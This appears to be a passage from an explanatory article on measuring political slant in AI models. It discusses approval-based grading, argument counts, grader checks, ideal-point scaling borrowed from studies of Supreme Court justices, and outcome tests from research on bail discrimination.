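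The results are much stronger for types of answer than for individual answers, because only about 19 people rated each of the 1,600 answers. The frontier also depends on which answers the study included. Average approval of 0.68 is a little below "agree", so someone could still write a better answer than GPT-5.4's balanced one.

### Why approval is not accuracy

Both sides might approve of an answer that contains a false statement, or dislike one that includes an inconvenient fact. Stray and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether people favour a carbon tax, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also suggest that seeking approval from opponents will encourage accuracy, presumably because each side will object to the other's falsehoods, but they haven't tested this.

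Readers can only object to errors they notice. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A reader who doesn't know a candidate's record could easily approve of an answer that gets it wrong. The study's 90 per cent failure rate for election answers combines failures of accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it doesn't measure slant.

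Accuracy can't replace approval either, because a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out other relevant facts. An audit needs a separate fact check that also compares how many errors each side's essays contain.

### Counting whose arguments appear

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* used a simpler rule. It asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

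| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Even Arya, which the social media company Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave answers with only left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as answers with only right-leaning ones. Gemini presented arguments from both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

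These figures look very different from the scores above 90 per cent that Claude models usually get on Anthropic's paired prompts, but both could be correct. A paired prompt specifies which side to argue, whereas the *Post* asked an open question. A model can argue either side very well when asked and still give only the left's arguments when the question doesn't specify a side.

The *Post*'s ranking also differs from the one based on approval. Conservatives and liberals approved of Grok's answers equally, yet Grok answered 40 per cent of the *Post*'s questions with only left-leaning arguments. Gemini did best in the *Post*'s test, but liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did. The two studies used different versions of both models, which could explain some of the difference. An answer can also mention both sides and still make one sound much more reasonable.

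The instructions mattered a great deal. The *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second argument. The post that opened the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reran the test on two of the models, removing these constraints step by step. The last step also dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. AI graders then rescored the answers under two stricter rules.

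| Version of the test | What counts as left | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Post*'s original | Only left-leaning arguments | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | Only left-leaning arguments | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | Only left-leaning arguments | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | Only left-leaning arguments | 16% | 0% |
| Rescored | Any preference for the left's arguments | 73% | 29% |
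| Rescored | Overall position left of centre | 67% | 16% |

The longer answers usually presented both sides, but GPT-5.5's still tended to favour the left. An auditor could report that 16 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were slanted, or 80 per cent, depending on the instructions, the questions and the coding rule. Claude was less slanted than GPT-5.5 in every version, so the comparison between the two models is much more robust than either model's own figure.

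The fringe questions show a weakness in measuring balance by counting arguments. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquering territory (that it could strengthen the economy), and the *Post*'s rule counted this as balance. Most Republicans don't hold that view, so an answer that omits it isn't necessarily unfair to them. However, the 30 per cent threshold is the writer's own choice, and a different one would keep different questions.

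### How to check a grader

Each way of grading answers a different question and can miss a different kind of slant.

| Grader | What it measures | Slant it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coder with fixed rules | Which side an outcome helps on a given issue | A biased choice of issue |
| AI model comparing two answers | Whether that model finds them equally helpful | Wording the model wrongly regards as neutral |
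| Readers judging slant | Which party an answer seems to favour | Omissions that readers don't notice |
| Readers on both sides rating approval | Whether both sides accept an answer | Errors that neither side notices |
| Count of arguments | Whether each side's case appears | A feeble version of one side's case |

Auditors should compare paired answers to find out whether a model serves both sides equally well, but they have to ask the public what it will accept. With either method, they can take some precautions against the grader's own bias.

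The easiest safeguard is to keep graders from knowing which model wrote an answer, as in Stray and colleagues' study. Graders usually can't avoid seeing which party an essay supports, but an auditor can test whether that affects their scores. The auditor can take a fundraising letter for a candidate who promises to publish the county's accounts, change only "Democrat" to "Republican", and have the grader score each version in a separate session. Any consistent difference in the scores comes from the grader, because the letters are otherwise identical.

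Using graders from several developers reveals each grader's quirks, and their disagreements can show that a scoring rule is vague. In the rerun of the *Post*'s test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 checked each other's scores. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 94 per cent of Fable's scores, while Fable accepted 85 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. They mostly disagreed about answers that mentioned a right-leaning idea but gave it little credence. Fable had counted some of these as presenting both sides, and the *Post*'s rule doesn't settle whether they do.

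Even when models agree, they may share a blind spot, so some of the labels have to come from people. The rerun's writer labelled 30 answers without seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, and the labels agreed with the scores on all 30. That is reassuring, although a grader with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent could pass this check by luck. The writer had also argued publicly that the *Post* was wrong, so labels from people on both sides of politics would be more convincing.

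A human check of an AI grader should report the grader's errors separately for each side. Suppose people review 100 left-coded and 100 right-coded answers and correctly label none of them as slanted, but the grader marks 2 of the left-coded answers and 10 of the right-coded ones as slanted. The grader agrees with the human labels 94 per cent of the time, yet its errors create an 8-point gap between the sides. If it had made 6 errors on each side, the agreement rate would be the same but there would be no gap.

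## Placing judges and models on a left-right scale

*New Measurement Technologies* (Ho and Morse, 2017) reviews a family of methods that look at which judges vote together to estimate each judge's position on a political scale, called an ideal point. These methods avoid having to label a vote as liberal if it sides with the defendant and conservative if it sides against. Robert Jackson, who sat on the Supreme Court in the 1940s and early 1950s, privately called this a "rather naive standard" when political scientists applied it to his votes.

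Researchers have placed AI models on the same left-right scale as Supreme Court justices. A result such as "to the left of Justice Kennedy" is easy to understand, but it depends on assumptions that don't always fit judges and fit AI models even less well.

### From a pattern of votes to a position

Suppose Adams, Baker and a third judge, Cole, hear 20 cases together and split two to one in every case. Adams dissents in 10 of them, Cole in 8 and Baker in 2. If the judges stand on a line and each case divides that line at a single point, the judge in the middle can never be the lone dissenter. Placing Baker in the middle therefore fits 18 of the 20 cases, compared with 12 for Cole and 10 for Adams. This calculation doesn't require deciding which outcomes were liberal.

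The usual method turns this idea into probabilities. Each case offers a choice between a liberal outcome at point L on the line and a conservative outcome at point C. A judge with ideal point θ dislikes an outcome more the further away it is, and the method measures this dislike by the squared distance. The strength of her preference for the conservative outcome is therefore

(θ − L)² − (θ − C)² = 2(C − L) × (θ − (L + C)/2).

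The last bracket compares the judge's position with the midpoint between the two outcomes. That midpoint is the case's difficulty, κ, and a judge who stands exactly there is equally likely to vote either way. The other factor, 2(C − L), becomes the discrimination parameter, β, once we measure it relative to the size of the random influences on a vote. If those influences follow a normal distribution, then

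probability of a conservative vote = Φ(β(θ − κ)).

Φ converts any number into a probability, so −1 becomes 16 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and 1 becomes 84 per cent. The table applies the formula to three cases, with Adams at −1, Baker at 0 and Cole at 1.

| Case | Difficulty | Discrimination | Adams | Baker | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 0 | 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Weak conservative argument | 1 | 1 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
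| Hardly political | 0 | 0.2 | 42% | 50% | 58% |

The words "difficulty" and "discrimination" come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* (Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues, 2005) uses a slightly different curve and no discrimination parameter. In its example, a student whose ability is 2.4 points above a question's difficulty has a 92 per cent chance of answering correctly. To place judges on a scale, researchers replace ability with conservatism and questions with cases.

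A computer then searches for the positions, difficulties and discrimination parameters that best fit all the votes. Researchers can code each vote simply as with or against the majority, as Epstein and colleagues point out in *Measuring Political Preferences*. If the majority in a case was liberal, that case's discrimination parameter comes out negative. Because the sign comes from the fit and not from a researcher's label, disputes like the one over which speakers were liberal don't affect the positions.

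The method finds the main division among the judges, which may not be between left and right, so someone still has to interpret what the line represents. One group of researchers concluded that judges on Norway's Supreme Court divided over how far to defer to the government. Judges on Estonia's Supreme Court divided over the proper scope of constitutional redress.

### Direction, origin and unit

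The votes can't determine the whole scale. In a case with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination parameter of 1, Adams has a 7 per cent chance of voting conservatively, Baker 31 per cent and Cole 69 per cent. Every row in this table gives these same probabilities.

| Version of the scale | Adams | Baker | Cole | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
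| Direction reversed | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Origin moved by 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Unit halved | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Researchers have to choose one version of the scale by assumption. They usually fix the direction by picking two judges who clearly differ and requiring one to have a negative position and the other a positive one, as Ho and Morse did with Justices Hugo Black and Felix Frankfurter. They typically fix the origin and unit by assuming in advance that positions cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

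The scale sets zero at the average judge, so a score of 0, like Baker's, does not mean a judge is neutral. If Adams sat with two judges well to her left, she would get a positive score without changing any of her votes.

Distances between judges' scores also require caution. *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices* (Lauderdale and Clark, 2012) explains that nine justices can split in only a limited number of ways, so their votes contain much less information about spacing than about order. It adds that Ho and Quinn (2010), in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, advise against relying on the distances between scores or on comparisons across time. Quinn helped create these scores.

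### Letting justices drift

A single position for a whole career can't show a justice changing her mind. In 2002, Andrew Martin and Quinn allowed positions to move from one annual term to the next:

position this term = position last term + random step.

A justice's steps from one term to the next average zero, and their typical size, τ, controls how fast she can drift. If τ is 0.1, a justice at 0.5 has about a two-in-three chance of being between 0.4 and 0.6 a term later, before considering her new votes. Unusual votes can move the estimate further, but it takes more of them when τ is small. If τ is zero, the justice never moves. τ depends on both the data and assumptions the researcher makes beforehand. Martin and Quinn publish scores for every justice from the October 1937 term through the October 2024 term.

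Drift is relative to the other justices, as Ho and Morse found when they applied these methods to Jackson. He took a year away from the Court to prosecute Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, and historians disagree about whether the experience changed him. Across all cases, he moved from near the middle of the Court to its right-hand end. But in cases about due process (the right to fair legal procedures), the result depended on how much the other justices were allowed to drift. When they had to stay almost still, Jackson appeared to move left. When everyone could drift, the change seemed to come from Frankfurter and another colleague, Stanley Reed, and the votes alone were not enough to tell which version was right.

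AI auditors have an advantage over researchers who study courts, because they can often rerun an old version of a model alongside the new one. With its settings fixed, the old version is a constant point of reference, which court researchers lack because every justice changes over time.

### When the cases change instead

A judge's position can also seem to move when only the cases have changed. If liberal litigants start asking for rulings further to the left, the midpoint between the two outcomes also moves left, say from 0 to −1. Baker, who stays at 0, now votes conservatively 84 per cent of the time instead of 50. A researcher who assumes that the mix of cases is constant will conclude that Baker has moved to 1.

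Martin-Quinn scores rely on such an assumption, and Lauderdale and Clark think it produces some implausible results. Judged by the median justice, the scores make the term that began in October 1972 the most conservative between 1937 and 2009. In that term, the Court recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* by seven votes to two. The scores also make the Court at the start of the 2005 term more liberal than at any time since 1968, although most observers would say it had moved right over those decades. According to Michael Bailey's *Bridge Ideal Points*, the Court of the early 1970s had moved right but was still relatively liberal, and was voting on an unusually liberal set of cases. Bailey makes terms comparable partly by using justices' later statements about how they would have voted in earlier cases.

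Kastellec and Lax produced the same kind of distortion with their simulated court. An auditor can avoid it by giving every version of a model the same prompts. If the prompts need updating, some of the old ones should stay in the set to link the old and new scales. Prompts used for years may end up in a model's training data, so the auditor should keep some private.

### Several issues on one line

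A single left-right scale can hide differences in a judge's position across areas of law. Between October 1967 and May 1969, the Supreme Court split in 175 cases. Lauderdale and Clark ranked the justices from left to right separately for the 91 cases about civil rights or criminal procedure and for the remaining 84. Justice Black was furthest right in the first group and third from the left in the second.

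They then tested how common such differences were, using 4,186 split decisions from 1953 to 2006. For each case, they used the justices' votes in other cases to predict how the justices would line up. One version gave all other cases equal weight. Others gave more weight to cases from around the same time, on the same issue, or closely linked by citations.

| Basis for prediction | Votes predicted wrongly | Share of all votes |
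|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the majority | 10,728 | 29.7% |
| All other cases count equally | 3,148 | 8.7% |
| Cases from around the same time count more | 2,944 | 8.1% |
| Cases linked by citations count more | 2,833 | 7.8% |
| Cases on the same issue count more | 2,792 | 7.7% |
| All three kinds of similarity | 2,534 | 7.0% |

Issues mattered more than time, although the best-known scores account only for changes over time. Every justice, including Antonin Scalia, was the median in at least one case. The improvement disappeared when Lauderdale and Clark shuffled the information about issues and dates, so it was not just a result of using a more flexible method.

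Even so, a single left-right ordering of the justices predicted 91 per cent of votes correctly. The ordering summarises well how justices usually divide, but it is a poor guide to how a particular justice will vote on a particular subject. An AI model's average position has the same weakness, so a buyer who cares about policing or immigration needs a separate result for that subject.

### What the case parameters reveal

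Most people who use these scores look only at the positions. Lerner, McCubbins and Renberg, in *The efficacy of measuring judicial ideal points*, call this a "mis-analogy" with exams. On a good exam, stronger students are more likely to get each question right, so all the discrimination parameters have the same sign. In Martin and Quinn's analysis the signs are inconsistent, and users discard the parameters without noticing the inconsistency. When Lerner and colleagues corrected for this, some justices' positions and some of the estimated medians changed.

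Examining the parameters is sound advice, but a negative sign is a warning only when the researcher has coded every vote by political direction. It then means that judges on the left were more likely to cast the supposedly conservative vote. If votes are coded as with or against the majority, the sign depends on which side won. Under any coding, a parameter close to zero means that the case had little to do with the main division.

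The formula also assumes that the chance of a given vote rises or falls steadily along the line. The article *Ends Against the Middle* deals with people at opposite ends who respond in the same way for opposite reasons. For example, a socialist might oppose a modest rise in the minimum wage because it is too small, while a libertarian might oppose it because it is a rise. The usual method can't represent this pattern, and the article's alternative fits votes from the Supreme Court and Congress better.

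In *Adler v. Board of Education* (1952), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that barred members of subversive organisations from jobs in public schools. Hugo Black and William Douglas dissented because they thought the law violated free speech, and Felix Frankfurter because he thought the Court should not have decided the case at all. The three votes look identical in the data, and Ho and Morse suspect that such cases partly explain why Frankfurter seemed to drift left. An AI model's answer of "oppose" to a question about the minimum wage is just as ambiguous unless the auditor also asks for its reasons.

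### Forty models and sixteen justices

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues placed 40 AI models on the same scale as the 16 Supreme Court justices who served at some point between 2006 and 2026. The study covers 1,749 of the Court's cases. They had individual justices' votes for 1,444 of these, and the rest were mostly brief orders without recorded votes.

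Aldahoul and colleagues told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, described a case, and asked it to answer "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". In some cases the options had other names, such as "Agree" and "Disagree". The researchers then applied a version of the formula above in which positions stay fixed over time. They set the direction of the scale by giving Scalia a positive position and Ruth Bader Ginsburg a negative one. Their chart shows 15 justices and 32 models. It omits Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted in only 12 of the cases, and the models that answered "Neither" more than half the time.

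All 32 models fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, the two justices the study describes as moderately conservative. The models nearest the centre included GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT-5.4 Mini. Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini and two small Llama models (3.2 1B and 3.1 8B) were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the Court's liberals.

A model placed to the left of Roberts and Kennedy is not necessarily to the left of every conservative on the Court, because Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett also came out closer to the centre than those two. Gorsuch's placement is also a reason to doubt the scale, since most observers consider him more conservative than either Roberts or Kennedy. He joined the Court only in 2017 and Kennedy left in 2018, so they voted on different sets of cases.

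On a simpler measure, the models showed less political lean. Most agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because the justices themselves often agree.

### The same models beside legislators and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the exercise with two other groups. They compared models with 1,327 members of Congress on 1,221 bills, telling each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives. They also compared the models with 60,000 Americans on 46 survey questions from 2022, telling each model to pretend to be a voter.

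Most models looked moderate on the main party dimension when compared with legislators, and liberal on a second dimension associated with civil rights. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. The order of some models also differed between the two comparisons.

| Model | Compared with justices | Compared with legislators | Compared with voters |
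|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 Turbo | Among the nearest to the centre | Among the most conservative models | Among the most liberal models |
| Nemotron 3 120B | Among the nearest to the centre | Not singled out | Among the most liberal models |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | Not singled out | Among the most liberal models | Among the most conservative models |

A change of reference group can explain why models as a whole look moderate in one comparison and liberal in another, but not why GLM 5 Turbo moved from one end of the models' range to the other. Either the role or the type of question must have affected some models differently from others.

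The type of question probably matters a great deal. The study measures consistency by scoring each answer +1 or −1, depending on which side it matches, and calculating the variance. If a share p of the answers match one side, the variance is

4 × p × (1 − p).

The variance is 0 when every answer matches the same side and 1 when the answers split evenly. On survey questions the models averaged 0.60, or a split of about 82 to 18. On court cases the median model scored 0.99, or about 55 to 45. The median justice scored 0.30, meaning she voted with her side's usual position about 92 per cent of the time.

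The models gave fairly consistent political answers to survey questions, but their answers on court cases were scattered. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the text of a case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. The survey is therefore better evidence of a political lean than the comparison with justices.

### How strong opinions can average out

A moderate score can come from moderate answers or from strong answers that cancel out. Suppose one model scores 0 on each of four issues, while another scores −2 on abortion and healthcare and +2 on policing and taxes. Both average 0, but they will give users very different answers about policing.

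Some real models show this pattern. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the pattern in open-ended conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues gave it and four other newer models political questions that people had once asked ChatGPT, and three AI graders classified the answers to 883 of the questions. They rated 20.4 per cent of Grok's answers liberal and 13.4 per cent conservative, compared with 12.8 and 6.5 per cent of ChatGPT's original answers. The gap between liberal and conservative answers was similar, at about 7 percentage points for Grok and 6 for ChatGPT, but Grok took a side much more often. The graders agreed with one another only modestly (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

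Most models lean left, with exceptions on some issues, so their liberal and conservative positions only partly cancel out. On the survey, roughly half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The models were also more consistent than the median voter.

### Do models remember the rulings?

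AI models suit these methods better than judges do in one respect. The formula assumes that everyone votes sincerely, but judges sometimes go along with a colleague to avoid a dissent. A model that answers alone has no colleagues to accommodate. However, it may have read about the case and its result, which the justices didn't know when they decided it.

A model that repeated memorized rulings in every case would always vote with the majority. Its estimated position would therefore be near the median justice's, however it would have decided the cases without memorizing them. If the Court moved right, the model would seem to move with it. For much of this period the median justice was Kennedy or Roberts, so memorization should shift models' estimated positions towards theirs.

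Every plotted model was to their left, and the models matched the two sides almost equally often, so the models probably didn't produce the main result by recalling every ruling. A model may still remember famous cases and guess at obscure ones, and it may even side with the dissent if it has read more criticism of a ruling than praise.

Auditors can test whether a model relies on memory of past rulings by comparing its answers on cases decided before and after its training data end, although there may be few later cases. They can also change the names and incidental details of a case and see whether the answer changes. A stronger test is to change a fact that mattered to the outcome, because a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the original ruling.

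### When guessing looks like ideology

The method gives a position to anyone who votes, even someone who votes by tossing a coin. If every case had a difficulty of −1 and a discrimination parameter of 1, a judge at −1 would vote conservatively half the time. A coin-tosser would too, so the method would put the coin-tosser at −1, next to Adams. Over 1,749 cases, the margin of error for that position would be small.

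This may have happened to Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model in the study. When Aldahoul and colleagues changed the order of the possible answers on bills, the model's new answers matched its old ones no better than chance (an agreement score of −0.10). The main analysis ranked it among the most liberal models on bills, but a simpler count of agreement with each party in one Congress ranked it among the most Republican.

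On court cases, changing the order hardly affected Llama's answers (0.96). However, this check would not detect a preference for the label "Side A" wherever it appears in the list. If Side A were the liberal side in 60 per cent of cases, a model that always chose it would look liberal regardless of what the cases said. The Swiss referendum study had a similar problem with models that nearly always voted No. The four models furthest to the left of the Court were all small, so their extreme positions may reflect their ability more than their politics.

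Auditors can check for this by swapping the labels as well as the order. They can also add made-up participants to the data, such as one that answers at random and one that always picks Side A. If a real model's position is near one of these and predicts its votes no better than chance, its score should not count as evidence of a lean.

### Whose disagreements define the scale

At most nine justices vote in a case, but up to 40 models do, so the models can have a large influence on the difficulty and discrimination parameters. If a case divided the justices by ideology and the models by how sympathetic one party sounded, a single pair of parameters could not describe both groups.

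A better approach is to estimate the case parameters from the justices' votes alone, keep them fixed, and then place the models. If the models' positions change a lot, the cases probably don't mean the same thing for both groups. Researchers can also test each case by checking whether models and justices with the same estimated position are equally likely to vote conservatively. Exam designers use this test, called differential item functioning, to find questions that work differently for different groups of students.

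### What the role-play adds

Telling a model to pretend to be a judge also affects what the study measures. The model may give the answer it considers right, imitate a typical justice, or guess what the Court would do. Aldahoul and colleagues accept that their results describe how a model answers in a given role.

They tested how the voter role affected the models' answers to survey questions. Among 33 models, answers given without the instruction to pretend had an average agreement score of 0.72 with the original answers, slightly lower than the 0.77 for prompts that kept the voter role but changed the wording. When the prompt asked the models to answer "as an LLM", the score was 0.62.

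These averages cover only the models that answered at least half the questions in every version, so they leave out the models for which the role mattered most. GLM 5 Turbo and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no questions without the instruction to pretend. GLM 5 Turbo also answered only 19 per cent when the researchers kept the role but reworded the prompt, so its place among the most liberal models on the survey depends on one wording. Tests with a voter role can't show how much difference the role of judge made.

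To find out what ordinary users would see, an auditor should leave out the judicial role and count refusals as a separate result. The role makes sense if a court is considering using the model to draft decisions. In either case, the auditor should vary who is asking, since that can also change the answers.

### A scale built for AI models

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) built a scale specifically for AI models instead of borrowing cases and justices. They started with two small or older models, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5, and trained a liberal and a conservative version of each, for a total of six models including the originals. Because they had trained four of the six to be partisan, they knew which end of the scale was liberal and which was conservative.

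The researchers wrote 105 test items on social and economic issues and had eight experts and peers review them. Each model responded to every item 105 times in its own words. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

The analysis has two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to avoid each item, and the second estimates the political direction of the answers it does give. Both use versions of the item response formula, but the second allows the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to be larger on some items than on others. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the ordinary models often avoided political questions rather than showing a lean.

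Separating refusals from answers is clearly better than treating a refusal as a moderate answer or leaving out models that refuse too often. It would help in a study like Aldahoul's, where "Neither" might be a refusal, a sign of confusion or a real view that both sides were wrong.

However, the study provides little evidence about AI models in general. Its 630 responses to each item come from only six models, four of which the researchers trained to be partisan. Asking the same model 105 times gives a precise estimate for that model but no information about others. Llama 3.2 1B was also an unfortunate choice, because it showed so little consistency in Aldahoul's tests. Wachter's study is therefore more useful for its method than as evidence that today's models have no political lean.

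### A position does not show equal treatment

Even a perfect scale would not measure most of what an audit of even-handedness needs. In the ballot example, it would put Adams well to the left and Baker nearer the centre, although only Baker treated the parties differently. None of the scaling studies asked a model to do the same task for both sides.

A model's position on the scale also doesn't show how the model affects the people who use it. Aldahoul and colleagues used their survey results to pick models that leaned left or right on four topics, then ran an experiment with 1,523 Americans that included three-minute conversations with the models. When the models behaved naturally, people's opinions did not move detectably towards the model's position (−0.2 percentage points). When the researchers secretly instructed the models to argue for a side, the effect was 10.6 points larger. The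 researchers measured opinions right after one conversation, so the experiment can't rule out a gradual effect from regular use.

A researcher could try to scale partiality itself by using only cases in which the party varies. Suppose Judge Diaz has the opposite record to Baker, restoring 14 of 20 Democrats to the ballot and 6 of 20 Republicans. In a dataset of judges like these two, the main division would be between those who favour Democrats and those who favour Republicans. Baker and Diaz would be at opposite ends of the scale, with Adams in the middle.

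But the middle of that scale would still not be neutral. If Republicans win more often before every judge, the method attributes this to the difficulty of their cases, whether they have better claims or all the judges share a bias. Likewise, it would attribute a bias shared by all the AI models to the difficulty of the prompts, and the scale would show only which models were more partial than others.

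## When one side's requests have more merit

A simple count of a model's refusals, like a left-right scale, can't separate bias from differences in merit. Matched prompts avoid this problem, but they don't show how a model treats the requests people really send, which may differ between the parties. To interpret a gap in real decisions, a researcher has to estimate m, the part due to merit.

### How a neutral filter refuses one side more often

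Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests from supporters of each of two invented parties, Gold and Silver. The chatbot's rules forbid false claims about how to vote, and 200 of the Gold requests and 100 of the Silver requests break this rule. A filter that ignores party and refuses exactly those requests will refuse 20 per cent of Gold's requests and 10 per cent of Silver's. Gold's supporters could truthfully complain that the chatbot refuses them twice as often as Silver's.

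A filter that refused 150 requests from each party would have equal refusal rates, but it would favor Gold. Even if it chose which requests to refuse as accurately as possible, it would let through 50 Gold requests that break the rule and refuse 50 Silver requests that don't.

The obvious remedy is to compare similar requests. Researchers on discrimination call this a benchmark test. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of comparing white and black loan applicants with the same credit score, income and savings, and notes that such tests usually assume the researcher has all the relevant information. The comparison can mislead if the lender knows something important that the researcher doesn't.

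Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) uses the example of redlining, in which a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods to exclude minority borrowers. A researcher who compares only borrowers from the same neighbourhood will find no discrimination, because the neighbourhood is how the lender discriminates. Someone auditing an AI model could make the same mistake by adjusting for a toxicity score. If the scoring software treats Gold's ordinary vocabulary as toxic, the adjustment will hide bias against Gold.

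### Judging decisions by how they turn out

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at the results of decisions instead. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may be accepting only exceptionally safe minority applicants. Researchers have applied this method, called the outcome test, to lending, policing and bail.

The test can fail when the two groups' risks have different distributions. A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the main risk is pretrial misconduct, such as missing a court date or committing a new crime. Suppose two groups of 100 defendants have the following risks.

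| Risk of misconduct if released | Defendants in group 1 | Defendants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 20 |
| 30% | 20 | 60 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |

Judge Evans releases everyone whose risk of misconduct is 30 per cent or less, which is 80 people from each group. On average, 12 of those from group 1 (15 per cent) and 20 of those from group 2 (25 per cent) commit misconduct. She appears to hold group 1 to a stricter standard under the outcome test, but she applies the same limit to both groups.

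Judge Flynn releases everyone in group 1 but keeps the 30 per cent limit for group 2. The misconduct rates are now 22 per cent for group 1 and 25 per cent for group 2, so the test still suggests a bias against group 1, even though Flynn favours that group.

Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. The averages include many people whose risk is well below the limit, so they are a poor guide to where the limit is. Comparing the marginal defendants, the riskiest ones a judge will release, avoids this problem. Evans's marginal defendants have a 30 per cent risk in both groups. Flynn's have a 50 per cent risk in group 1 but a 30 per cent risk in group 2, so Flynn is applying a double standard.

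Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can also make the outcome test misleading in real data. Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates each group's risk distribution and decision threshold together.

### Finding the marginal defendants

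Court records don't show which defendants were marginal. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018), Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found a way to study these defendants in Miami and Philadelphia, where bail judges are assigned almost at random.

Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 white defendants, and the police rearrest 14 of them. A more lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 80, and the police rearrest 18. The ten extra releases lead to four extra rearrests, so the marginal white defendants have a 40 per cent risk of rearrest. If ten extra releases of black defendants lead to only two extra rearrests, the marginal black defendants have a 20 per cent risk, so the judges are willing to take a bigger risk with white defendants.

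In the real data, the rearrest rate was about 22 or 23 percentage points higher for marginal white defendants than for marginal black defendants, depending on the estimation method. Simple averages suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants, much as they did for Judge Flynn.

Arnold and colleagues also tried two earlier tests on the same data, and neither found racial bias. One compares averages, which works only if everyone of the same race carries the same risk. The other compares white and black judges, so it can detect bias only if one group is more biased than the other. With their own test, Arnold and colleagues found bias among both white and black judges, which is one reason they attribute it to inaccurate stereotypes about risk rather than to racial hostility.

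This calculation assumes that judges affect rearrests only through the decision to release, and that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, plus some others. If the two judges disagree about who is dangerous, comparing them no longer isolates marginal defendants. The analysis also treats bail as a choice between release and detention, although judges often set a sum of money that the defendant may not be able to pay.

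Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy later questioned whether the test is logically valid. The original researchers replied in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020) that their critics use a different and incomplete definition of racial bias. More data can't settle this disagreement over definitions.

### What detained defendants would have done

Even a perfect comparison of marginal defendants can miss what economists call statistical discrimination. Suppose a judge uses race to predict risk, her predictions are accurate on average, and she detains anyone whose risk she estimates at above 30 per cent. Two defendants have identical files except for race, and she estimates the risk at 28 per cent for the white defendant and 32 per cent for the black defendant. She releases only the white defendant, even if both would have behaved well. The outcome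 test doesn't detect this unequal treatment, because she applies the same limit to both races.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) therefore asked whether judges are equally likely to release white and black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They studied New York City, where judges had released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than black defendants.

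Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but a researcher who knows each group's average risk can work backwards from it, as in this made-up example.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 80 | 71 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 12 | 15 |
| Would commit misconduct if the judge released everyone | 20 | 30 |
| Release rate among those who would | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% |
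| Release rate among those who would not | 68 ÷ 80 = 85% | 56 ÷ 70 = 80% |

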